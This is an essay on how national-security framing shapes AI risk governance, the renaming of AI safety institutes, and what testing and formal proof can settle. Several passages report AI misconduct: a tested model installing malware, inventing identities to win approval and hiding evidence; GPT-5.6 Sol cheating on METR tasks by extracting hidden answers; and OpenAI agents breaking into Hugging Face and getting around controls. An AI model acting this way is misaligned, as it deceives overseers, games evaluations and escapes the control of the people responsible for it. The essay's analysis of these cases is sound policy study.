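In a 2023 dissertation, Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states so often fail to act on dangers to human survival. He argued that because no world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, the response depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders may accept limits on themselves if they think mainly about the danger to everyone, but if they think mainly about national survival, they fear one another more than the shared danger, and each tries to get ahead. Sears called the resulting inaction "macrosecuritization failure".

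One of Sears's cases was atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed international control, but the Soviet Union wouldn't give up building a bomb while America still had its own. The talks failed and both countries built large arsenals. In another case, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the great powers did agree to a ban. Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence, and what leaders believed about the threat.

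Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, used this argument against *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm. *Situational Awareness* argued that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must build it before China does. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". He feared that the essay would help create the race it described. Once officials believe that coming second means destruction, they may race even when the rival is far behind, as Americans did during the Cold War over a "missile gap" that didn't exist. A pause or a joint project would then look like surrender. If one country seemed close to a technology that could defeat nuclear deterrence, another might attack first.

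Aschenbrenner replies that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country that is two years ahead can spend six months making its systems safe, which would be impossible with a lead of two months. Some people who share Futerman's worries also think security officials may be the only ones able to get strong measures past political opposition. Futerman doubts that a government would use its lead to work on safety, because officials who had justified the project as a matter of survival would find it hard to slow down.

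Historical cases can't settle this argument. Sears studied three in detail, but one of them was AI, so the forecast rests mostly on two finished cases and some shorter ones. AI also differs from the first atomic bombs, which governments built in secret, because private companies are building advanced AI. And unlike a bomb, an AI system could act on its own. If it escaped control, it might harm the country that built it, which gives even a selfish government a reason for restraint.

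Sears's definition also causes trouble. An episode counts as a failure if states don't do enough to reduce the danger. Showing that talk of national security *caused* the failure requires ruling out the possibility that the problem was simply hard, and that leaders turned to national defence because cooperation had already broken down.

National motives can also protect other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears a biological attack and makes DNA suppliers screen their orders, which also makes attacks on its neighbours harder. Similarly, American companies that guard their models against Chinese spies also keep them from terrorists. States began to dismantle their biological weapons for national reasons, and negotiated the convention afterwards. That is one of Sears's own cases, so national security framing can't always lead to failure. What officials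 fear probably matters more, because a government shares an interest with its rivals when it fears a pathogen or an uncontrolled machine, but not when it fears losing to them.

### Who speaks for humanity

Sears had earlier proposed a policy of "existential security", which would put human survival at its centre. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, thought he had raised an important question but warned that such a policy would itself be a claim to power. A powerful state or a small group of experts would probably decide what humanity needs protection from and which emergency measures are justified, and Hobson and Corry feared "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They pointed out that people have often invoked "humanity" and "civilisation" to justify violence against those they left out.

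Hobson and Corry also object to treating a risk as if it were a threat. A threat is close and direct, so an emergency over it can end. Risks are possibilities, and there will always be more of them, so the emergency might never end if governments may take emergency powers against anything that could one day destroy civilisation. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on destructive technologies as a sign that this could lead to surveillance of the whole planet.

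The warning is about how governments would use their power, and it is not evidence about how likely AI is to cause extinction. Time limits and independent oversight for any emergency measure would partly answer the objection, but someone would still have to choose the overseers.

### The institutes that dropped "safety"

In 2025, three official bodies removed "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The renamed AI Security Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would also work with defence scientists and set up a team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to address criminal misuse.

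Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with dropping bias, since the institute had previously counted biased outputs among the harms it covered. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. Bias therefore remained a government concern, but the team that tests models before their release no longer covered it, so the government was presumably less likely to notice a biased model early.

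According to the British announcement, the AI Safety Institute gave up some topics, added work on crime and kept its research on dangerous abilities when it became the AI Security Institute. Two outside accounts disagree about the change, and neither matches the announcement very well. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, a trade news report, describes a move away from bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" towards cybersecurity and crime. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the new mandate as broader than the old one.

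The Center for AI Policy had feared that the institute would neglect systems that fail without anyone misusing them. Kyle's letter gave some reassurance by saying that Britain could not afford to ignore risks from the models themselves, and the institute's later work gives more. Its first report on trends, published in December 2025, covered early signs of autonomy as well as cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos model. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that the model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence, though nobody had specifically told it to do these things.

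On 3 June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* tasked it with testing for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center would also look for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' systems, serve as the industry's main contact in government and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation. Voluntary testing agreements with developers would continue.

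The department didn't list any topics it was dropping, but it didn't mention bias or loss of control over a model. Officials could use the word "demonstrable" to put off work on catastrophes, because nobody can demonstrate one in advance. They could also accept a laboratory test as a demonstration, in which case little would change.

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In the same statement he promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards, and Carvao (2025) called his language "somewhat contradictory". In a later article, Carvao argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw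 the old institute's core mission continuing under the new name. Both readings have some support, since the centre kept its tests for weapons and hacking while its stated purpose moved closer to helping industry.

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members, including Britain, the United States and the EU, had launched it a year earlier to promote cooperation on AI safety. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Members continued to compare testing methods, and later met in Seoul to work on a guide to good practice. The new name omits both "safety" and "security", which may have suited the group because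 the British institute had just put "security" in its own name and the American one had chosen "innovation".

Only the British change looks like what theorists call securitization. Lutnick used the language of national security but wanted fewer restrictions on companies, whereas a securitizing actor normally asks for more power to impose them.

### Looking for exceptional measures in 2026

Some measures are clearly not exceptional. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that Biden's order made developers report their training and test results, as drug companies and aircraft makers already do. They think government control of every AI system above a certain level of ability would probably require securitization first. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China asked for something similarly drastic, a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The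 request alone doesn't show that Congress agreed.

By October 2026, the British government had new reasons for alarm, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, warned that a major cyberattack on Britain was likely. He called the country's dependence on foreign technology "a question of national security" and promised to "use every power at our disposal", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government's planned measures were much milder than this language. It would extend two pilot projects that had found over a thousand weaknesses in its computer systems, examine stronger legal protections and plan for incidents involving AI agents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers.

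Narayan used urgent language but didn't ask Parliament to set aside any rules, so an audience had no exceptional measure to accept. The AI Security Institute still couldn't approve or ban a model, and it depended on voluntary agreements to see models before release.

Those agreements had just proved fragile. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* notes that the reports came from Politico, which relied on two anonymous sources. The British institute confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but didn't say why. By 12 October, Narayan could say that the institute was testing the latest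 generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

If the reports are accurate, this is the clearest example of an exceptional measure among these cases. American officials interfered with an ally's established arrangement, apparently without announcing it, and the audience was a few company executives. The episode also fits Sears's argument, because a national review took priority over shared testing. But it was a request, it seems to have lasted only weeks, and the companies may have had their own reasons for complying. The accord that American AI companies signed at the White House in September was also voluntary.

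OpenAI took one of the most drastic steps of the year when it stopped training its most capable models after they got around its controls. No parliament or president had required it to stop. Securitization theorists usually study how governments take emergency powers, so their framework does not obviously apply to a company that treats its own product as an emergency.

The Paris School's account, which focuses on routine work, fits Britain better. The institute gained partners in the Home Office and the defence ministry, and in 2025 it hired Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took this as a sign that the focus on national security would last. These links could gradually change which dangers the institute's staff notice, without any vote in Parliament.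 They could also just be the contacts anyone would need to study cyberattacks.

### Other explanations for the new names

The governments may have had commercial motives. Britain announced its institute's new name together with a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, under a headline about economic growth. Lutnick's department wanted American companies to dominate international standards. Commercial interest explains why both governments presented testing as a help to industry, but it doesn't explain the team on criminal misuse, which had little to offer investors. The timing of the British partnership also doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the new name.

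A change of government explains more of the American case than the British one. Less than five months after Trump returned to office in January 2025, his commerce secretary renamed an institute created under Biden and attacked earlier regulation. In Britain, Labour had been in power for seven months and was reshaping a body the Conservatives had set up. Kyle may also have wanted to stay close to the new American administration, but he didn't give that as a reason.

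Kyle's own explanation was that AI had become more capable in ways that mattered for national security. The institute's figures support this. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Kyle's former department, DSIT. In April 2026, after the institute showed that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

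There is good reason to study hacking as AI models get better at it, but research on bias could have continued with a larger budget or a second team. The models' improvement at hacking can't explain the institutes' names, because officials in different countries chose different names as the same kinds of models improved. When Britain's AI Security Institute agreed in May 2026 to share its findings on AI and cyberattacks with its Australian counterpart, the Australian body was still called the AI Safety Institute.

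## What measurement and proof settle, and what they leave open

Britain's AI Security Institute and Australia's AI Safety Institute use different words for their work, but they should get about the same score if they give the same model the same hacking tasks under the same conditions. The best argument against treating safety as entirely a social construction starts from cases like this.

Once someone has specified the harm to avoid, the conditions of use and the level of risk that is too high, whether the system stays below that level doesn't depend on who describes it. A ladder manufacturer might promise that the top step will carry 150 kilograms for a minute without bending more than five millimetres. The manufacturer, a rival firm and an injured customer's lawyer may hope for different results, but they will get the same one if they load the step and measure it.

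Agreement can't make such a promise true. A banknote keeps its value as long as people accept it, but a ladder that everybody trusts can still break, and then they find out they were all wrong. That couldn't happen if their agreement made the ladder strong.

Constructivists can reply that people choose the specification. Ziosi and colleagues write that this early stage of risk management determines which impacts assessors emphasise, whom they consult and how they measure success. The argument allows for this, since it applies only once a specification exists. A harder objection is that people must also agree on what counts as measurement or proof. If they don't, even a precise specification may not end the dispute.

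### Agreeing on arithmetic

Even computer arithmetic has required this sort of agreement. Computers can't store indefinitely small numbers, so designers had to decide what to do when a result was too close to zero. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how the computer maker Digital stored such results as zero, while a rival scheme, close to what Intel was building, kept a less precise version of the tiny number.

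Suppose a program calculates Y − X, gets one of these tiny results, and then adds X back. The rival scheme gives Y, as school arithmetic does, but Digital's gives X. The rival scheme was harder to build, however, and Digital's supporters could point to other calculations in which it lost most of its accuracy. Neither side could prove that its scheme was better overall, and both companies had money at stake. A committee that began work in 1977 voted for the rival scheme in 1980, and it became an official standard in 1985.

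Ordinary arithmetic didn't determine that choice. But once the committee had made it, engineers from Digital and Intel could test a chip against the standard and get the same answer.

### What "proved" meant for VIPER

In the 1980s, a three-person team at a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed VIPER, a microprocessor for equipment that could kill people if it failed. No one can test every combination of inputs and internal states in a complicated chip, so the team wanted to prove mathematically that the design was correct. They described it at four levels, from a list of what each instruction should do down to a plan of the individual logic gates, and planned to prove that each level correctly carried out the one above.

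John Cullyer, who led the team, proved the top link by hand in three weeks. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University redid the proof with a program that spelled out every logical step. This took six months and more than a million steps. She found that the second-level description was wrong, which invalidated Cullyer's proof. Among other errors, it had the chip check for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. Cohn corrected the description and completed the proof. She then began to prove that the third level carried out the first, but stopped after about seven million steps because the research no longer justified the effort.

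The VIPER chip was already on sale. A 1988 advertisement by Digby Dyke, managing director of Charter Technologies, promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. Charter was a small firm that had bought licences to sell VIPER tools.

An independent review commissioned by NASA, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), concluded that engineers had simulated and checked VIPER extensively but had not formally verified it. Cohn's proof of the top link was the only complete formal proof, and it was not formally connected to the work on the lower levels. In January 1991, Charter sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before a judge could rule on what a mathematical proof is, and by then nobody had found a fault in the chips.

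MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, wrote that the controversy revealed "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'". Robert Boyer and J Moore, colleagues of Brock and Hunt, defined a formal proof as a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed mechanical rules. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, objected that this definition would leave most of mathematics unproven. Mathematicians usually accept shorter arguments that their colleagues have read and discussed. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued in 1979 that this discussion is what makes a proof trustworthy, and that people should therefore put less trust in a machine's million-step verification that no one can read.

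This supports the constructivists less than it seems to. Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft of Brock and Hunt's report. VIPER's designers and their critics could both see that its design was unproved by Boyer and Moore's definition. They still disagreed about whether a less formal argument should be good enough for a chip that might control a weapon or a railway crossing, which depends partly on how much doubt people will tolerate. In April 1991, the ministry answered this question for its own purchases with a standard in which it distinguished a "Formal Proof" from a "Rigorous Argument" and preferred formal proof.

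Cullyer's hand proof was wrong, even though he was an expert and presumably accepted it. That is also a problem for the view that a proof is simply an argument that experts accept.

MacKenzie predicted that people would eventually fight in court over the rules of logic themselves. Some mathematicians reject the law of the excluded middle (that either a statement or its negation must be true) for infinite sets. Cohn's program relied on that law. When MacKenzie wrote, he knew of no computer proof that anyone had rejected for this reason. If someone did reject one, both sides could still agree that the proof was valid under one set of rules and invalid under the other.

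### What a proof leaves out

A proof of a hardware design relates one description of the design to another. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn pointed out that logic can't prove that these descriptions match the designers' intentions or the physical chip. The top-level description of the VIPER microprocessor didn't cover what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond, so even a complete proof would have left those behaviours unverified. Cohn once swapped the names of two lines while translating a diagram into logic, and derived plausible results from the faulty version before she noticed.

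Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* reports that the philosopher James Fetzer called the idea of proving programs correct a "category mistake", because programs have to run on imperfect machines. John Kershaw, VIPER's project leader when Brock and Hunt reported, accepted that strict mathematics doesn't justify a claim to have proved any physical device. Fetzer's objection is correct but limited, since a proof can still rule out a large class of design errors.

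Companies still announce formal verification in ways that make it easy to overestimate what has been proved. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces evidence that a program has run correctly. Seven months later, Gunton (2026) discussed a bug in the product in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* and wrote that the verification had established strong security properties for "certain parts" of the product.

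Engineers can look systematically for parts of a program that the specification doesn't constrain. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, do this by identifying the parts that someone could replace arbitrarily without making the verification fail. The proof gives no assurance about those parts.

A proof might establish that a piece of software never lets an AI agent contact a computer outside an approved list, but not that the list is sensible. It also couldn't establish that the agent gives harmless advice unless someone first turned "harmless" into a formula and persuaded other people that the formula was right.

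### Thirty thousand trials

Where nobody can write such a formula, testers can count failures. Suppose a company says that its model recommends a dangerous drug dose less than once in 10,000 answers. If the true rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the probability of *n* answers without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants *n* to be large enough that a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would get through the whole test at most 5% of the time:

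0.9999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

This is where the figure of about 30,000 comes from. If the model fails once, the tester needs about 47,400 answers in total to reach the same confidence. The company and its critics would calculate the same numbers.

The critic might still object to the 95% confidence level, because one in 20 models with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass. Reducing this to one in 100 would take about 46,000 answers without a failure. We can calculate how much testing a higher confidence level requires, but someone has to decide whether the extra confidence is worth the extra testing.

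Test trials can easily fail to be independent. A tester might ask 300 different questions 100 times each and count 30,000 answers. If the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, the repetitions add nothing, and the tester has only 300 useful trials, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 100.

The result also holds only for the conditions that the tester sampled. If 2% of real users write in a language missing from the test, and the model fails once in every 100 answers to them, those users alone would produce two failures per 10,000 answers overall, twice the limit. Attackers raise the failure rate further by searching for the questions that the tester left out.

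Testing alone is impractical for very rare failures. A manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or some 342,000 years of continuous flight, to show with 95% confidence that an aircraft meets the American limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours. Manufacturers can instead estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of individual parts, as nuclear engineers do, but AI developers lack comparable records.

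### The biology trial

Some dangers of AI depend on what people manage to do with it. A model may answer expert questions about viruses correctly, yet a beginner who follows its advice may still ruin the experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how AI assistance affects beginners' performance in a laboratory.

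The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teachers. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

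Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few did, the trial was too small to answer its main question well. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

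Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 recorded steps in the procedures. After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the value lies between 0.74 and 2.62. Participants in both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

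From the same trial, a company could truthfully report that AI did not significantly help beginners make a virus, and a campaigner could truthfully report an estimated improvement of about 40%. Both would have to accept that four people succeeded in one group and five in the other.

Even these counts depend on how success is defined. After the laboratory work ended, but before anyone learned which participants had used AI, the team cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure. They thought the original was unrealistic given the materials they had supplied. They didn't know who would benefit from the change, so they couldn't have chosen the new figure to favor one group. Anyone with the measurements could recount the successes using the original figure.

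Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, both of which would make a real attempt harder. They used models from mid-2025 and had only four hours of training in using them, so newer models or more skilled users might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do.

### One model and three time horizons

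In the biology trial, the uncertainty came mostly from having too few successes. When METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the difficulty was deciding what counted as a success.

METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

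Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
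|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put Sol roughly level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

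The scoring rule should depend partly on what the reader wants to know. A company that wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone worried about models escaping their restrictions should take the theft seriously, since finding a hole in a test environment is itself a skill. But the 270-hour figure is a poor measure for almost any purpose, including this one, because a model that steals the answer to a long task hasn't shown that it can do the task.

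METR still concluded that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and better tests could overturn it.

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. Such control can affect whether the public learns of a measured result, such as how often Sol cheated. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

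### An event and what people call it

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Investigators can use both companies' records to find out which systems the agents entered, when, and what instructions they had received. Those facts don't depend on whether journalists or ministers mention them.

People could describe the event as a cyberattack, a failed experiment or a loss of control. Some of these descriptions can be checked against the facts: "loss of control" would be wrong if OpenAI's staff had told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Other differences are about emphasis. Calling the event a cyberattack draws attention to the victim and suggests that the police or security services should respond, while calling it a failed experiment suggests that OpenAI's engineers should fix it.

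The response was also a choice. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, but it could have paused for two days or stopped altogether, and no one could have determined from the records of the intrusion which was right. Securitization theory helps explain why people chose one description or response over another, but Hugging Face couldn't use it to work out which of its systems to repair.

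### The argument from inductive risk

So far the measurements have looked separate from the values of the people who use them. Some philosophers deny that scientists can keep the two apart. Their argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. The best-known version comes from Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, sets it out in steps much like these:

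1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must decide that its probability is high enough.
3. Deciding what is high enough requires a value judgement.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

The third step rests on the fact that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one might be wrong. How sure she should be before accepting it depends on how bad the mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

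OpenAI restricted Astra when it could not rule out Critical abilities. That decision fits this pattern, since the company treated a missed danger as worse than an unnecessary precaution.

Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first step. He argued that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accepting or rejecting them, and that other people use those probabilities to make decisions. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions with very different stakes, so no single level of evidence would suit them all. If a chemist reports a 2% chance that a batch is contaminated, one customer can use it in paint and another can refuse it for medicine.

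Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis is different from accepting a claim about that confidence. This seems right, but it doesn't address the decisions scientists make before they have a probability to report.

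Heather Douglas focused on those decisions in a 2000 article. One of her examples was a set of rat liver slides from research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist has to judge a borderline slide one way or the other, and can reasonably consider whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to report a false one. Any probability of cancer that statisticians later calculate will depend on such decisions.

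Another way to resist Rudner is to separate believing a hypothesis from acting on it, as Isaac Levi did in an exchange that Audi reviews. Someone can believe that a gun is unloaded and still refuse to point it at a friend. This distinction keeps some practical concerns out of what a scientist believes, but a regulator also has to act, by approving or rejecting a model.

### Applying the argument to the biology trial

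Hong and colleagues mostly did what Jeffrey wanted. They reported an 85.5% probability that AI improves a beginner's chances on a typical task of this kind, and they didn't declare the models safe or dangerous.

An official could then decide whether to require safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that AI gives beginners enough help to matter, *F* the harm from requiring unnecessary safeguards, and *M* the harm from failing to require necessary ones. Safeguards are worth requiring if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). An official who thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless precaution should require safeguards when *p* is above 5%, while one who thinks a needless precaution is nine times as bad as a missed danger should wait until *p* is above 90%. If *p* is 85.5%, the first official would require safeguards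 and the second would not, even if they agree about the trial.

But 85.5% is the probability of any improvement, however small. The official would have to decide how large an improvement matters and then ask for the probability of one at least that large. She would also have to choose between estimates, since the same statistical model gave a 77.8% probability that AI improves the chance of completing the three core tasks. Jeffrey's division of labour works here only if scientists and officials discuss the question before the scientists calculate the answer.

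Douglas's point applies to the design of the trial. The team made the trial large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the large effect they expected, which left a high risk of missing a smaller one. A team that worried more about overlooking a modest danger might have recruited more people or run the trial for longer, if it had the money. The team also had to choose which steps to leave out and how much virus counted as success. Each of these choices could affect the final probability, although practical limits probably explain them better than anyone's attitude to biological weapons.

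Rudner's conclusion is right about many decisions in safety research, but it doesn't make the findings a matter of opinion. Value judgements influenced how many people the team recruited and what they counted. Once the laboratory work was over and the definition of success was fixed, value judgements could not change the number of successes.

### What framing can change

The way officials describe AI can influence which tests get funding, which harms go into the specification and how much evidence officials demand before acting. It can also change the risk itself, but only through how people respond. If ministers call a model a weapon, its developer may restrict access to it, or criminals may become more interested in stealing it, and either response would change the chance of an attack.

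Wording can directly affect a measurement. METR thinks that the instructions given to a model influence how often it cheats. A tester who explicitly forbids a shortcut may see less cheating than one who assumes the model will avoid it. The cheating rate still isn't subjective, because the instructions are part of the test conditions and another tester can use the same words to check the result.

Once people have agreed on the conditions for judging a result, framing can't make a false result true. Rita Floyd's requirement that a threat be real before a government takes emergency measures depends on this. A harm also doesn't disappear when an institution stops classing it as a safety problem, so models were no less biased after Britain's institute dropped bias from its work.

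## Who may set the acceptable level

In 1976 Chauncey Starr and two colleagues divided decisions about risk between experts and society. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, who want to revive this division, experts were to study a risk's causes, size and distribution and look for ways to reduce it, while society was to decide how much of it to bear. Starr thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with estimating the risk, and that letting technical experts also make the decision is a sign of autocracy.

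An engineer might tell a town council that its dam has a 1 in 5,000 chance of bursting next year and that a £3 million repair would halve that chance. She knows more about dams than anyone on the council. But the money could also pay for a clinic, and she can't work out from her knowledge of dams which one the town should prefer.

Starr didn't keep entirely to this division of roles, since he also recommended an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power. The Royal Society's study group did much the same when it judged what risk of death at work might be acceptable. Experts can suggest a level without taking over the decision, provided someone else can reject it. So the division makes most sense as a rule about who has the final say.

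### The charge against developers

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations now have the final say on how much risk is acceptable. No legislature or regulator has agreed on a risk tolerance for AI, so the companies' own frameworks set it. This leaves people with a stake in selling the technology to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military AI, where they think companies use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards. They warn that these lower standards could spread to civilian systems such as power grids.

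They also accuse developers of "safety revisionism", or keeping engineering terms while changing their meaning. In engineering, a safe system doesn't harm people or its surroundings, even when it works as its designers intended. AI developers often use "safety" to mean alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues the goals its makers or users intend. A model that is aligned in this sense could still mistranslate an intercepted phone call and lead an army to bomb the wrong house.

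A traditional safety case is an argument that a system meets a target already derived from a tolerable level of risk. In the version of Google DeepMind's framework that Khlaaf and Myers West examined, the safety case helped to set the target for a model's safeguards, so the developer could influence the standard it had to meet. Khlaaf and Myers West also object when a developer makes a safety case that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining catastrophe.

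I find the complaint about safety cases more convincing than the one about alignment.

 

A safety argument can hardly fail if the people making it also choose its target. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had put them in charge of a power grid or a weapon. The agents' own tendencies were the hazard, so even a traditional engineer would have had to study them. Khlaaf and Myers West had dismissed such concerns as speculative a year earlier.

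### What developers can answer

Developers can point out that there was no public level for them to override. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that agreeing on one is arduous and can take "years or decades". A company that had waited for one would have released its models without any rules. This is a good reason for a company to choose a provisional level, but not to leave that level unstated.

Many people inside the companies want governments to do more. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't propose a level of risk at which the tools should be used.

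Khlaaf and Myers West use aviation to counter another argument, that new systems need new methods. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against requirements for its use and have no test for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf and Myers West would likewise have assessors examine a model for one use at a time. This suits a hospital or an army choosing a model for a known task, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a general-purpose model, or whether to keep training it.

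Developers also hold most of the evidence, including unreleased models and records of what their agents have done. This makes them essential to estimating the risk, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk others should bear, just as keeping the maintenance records doesn't entitle a reactor's operator to decide that. A government can require a company to share its evidence, but until it does, outsiders can hardly judge whether the company has kept the risk within any given level.

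### What became of the Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments and companies agreed to share the work of setting the acceptable level of risk. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also agreed to take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain how they chose the thresholds. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

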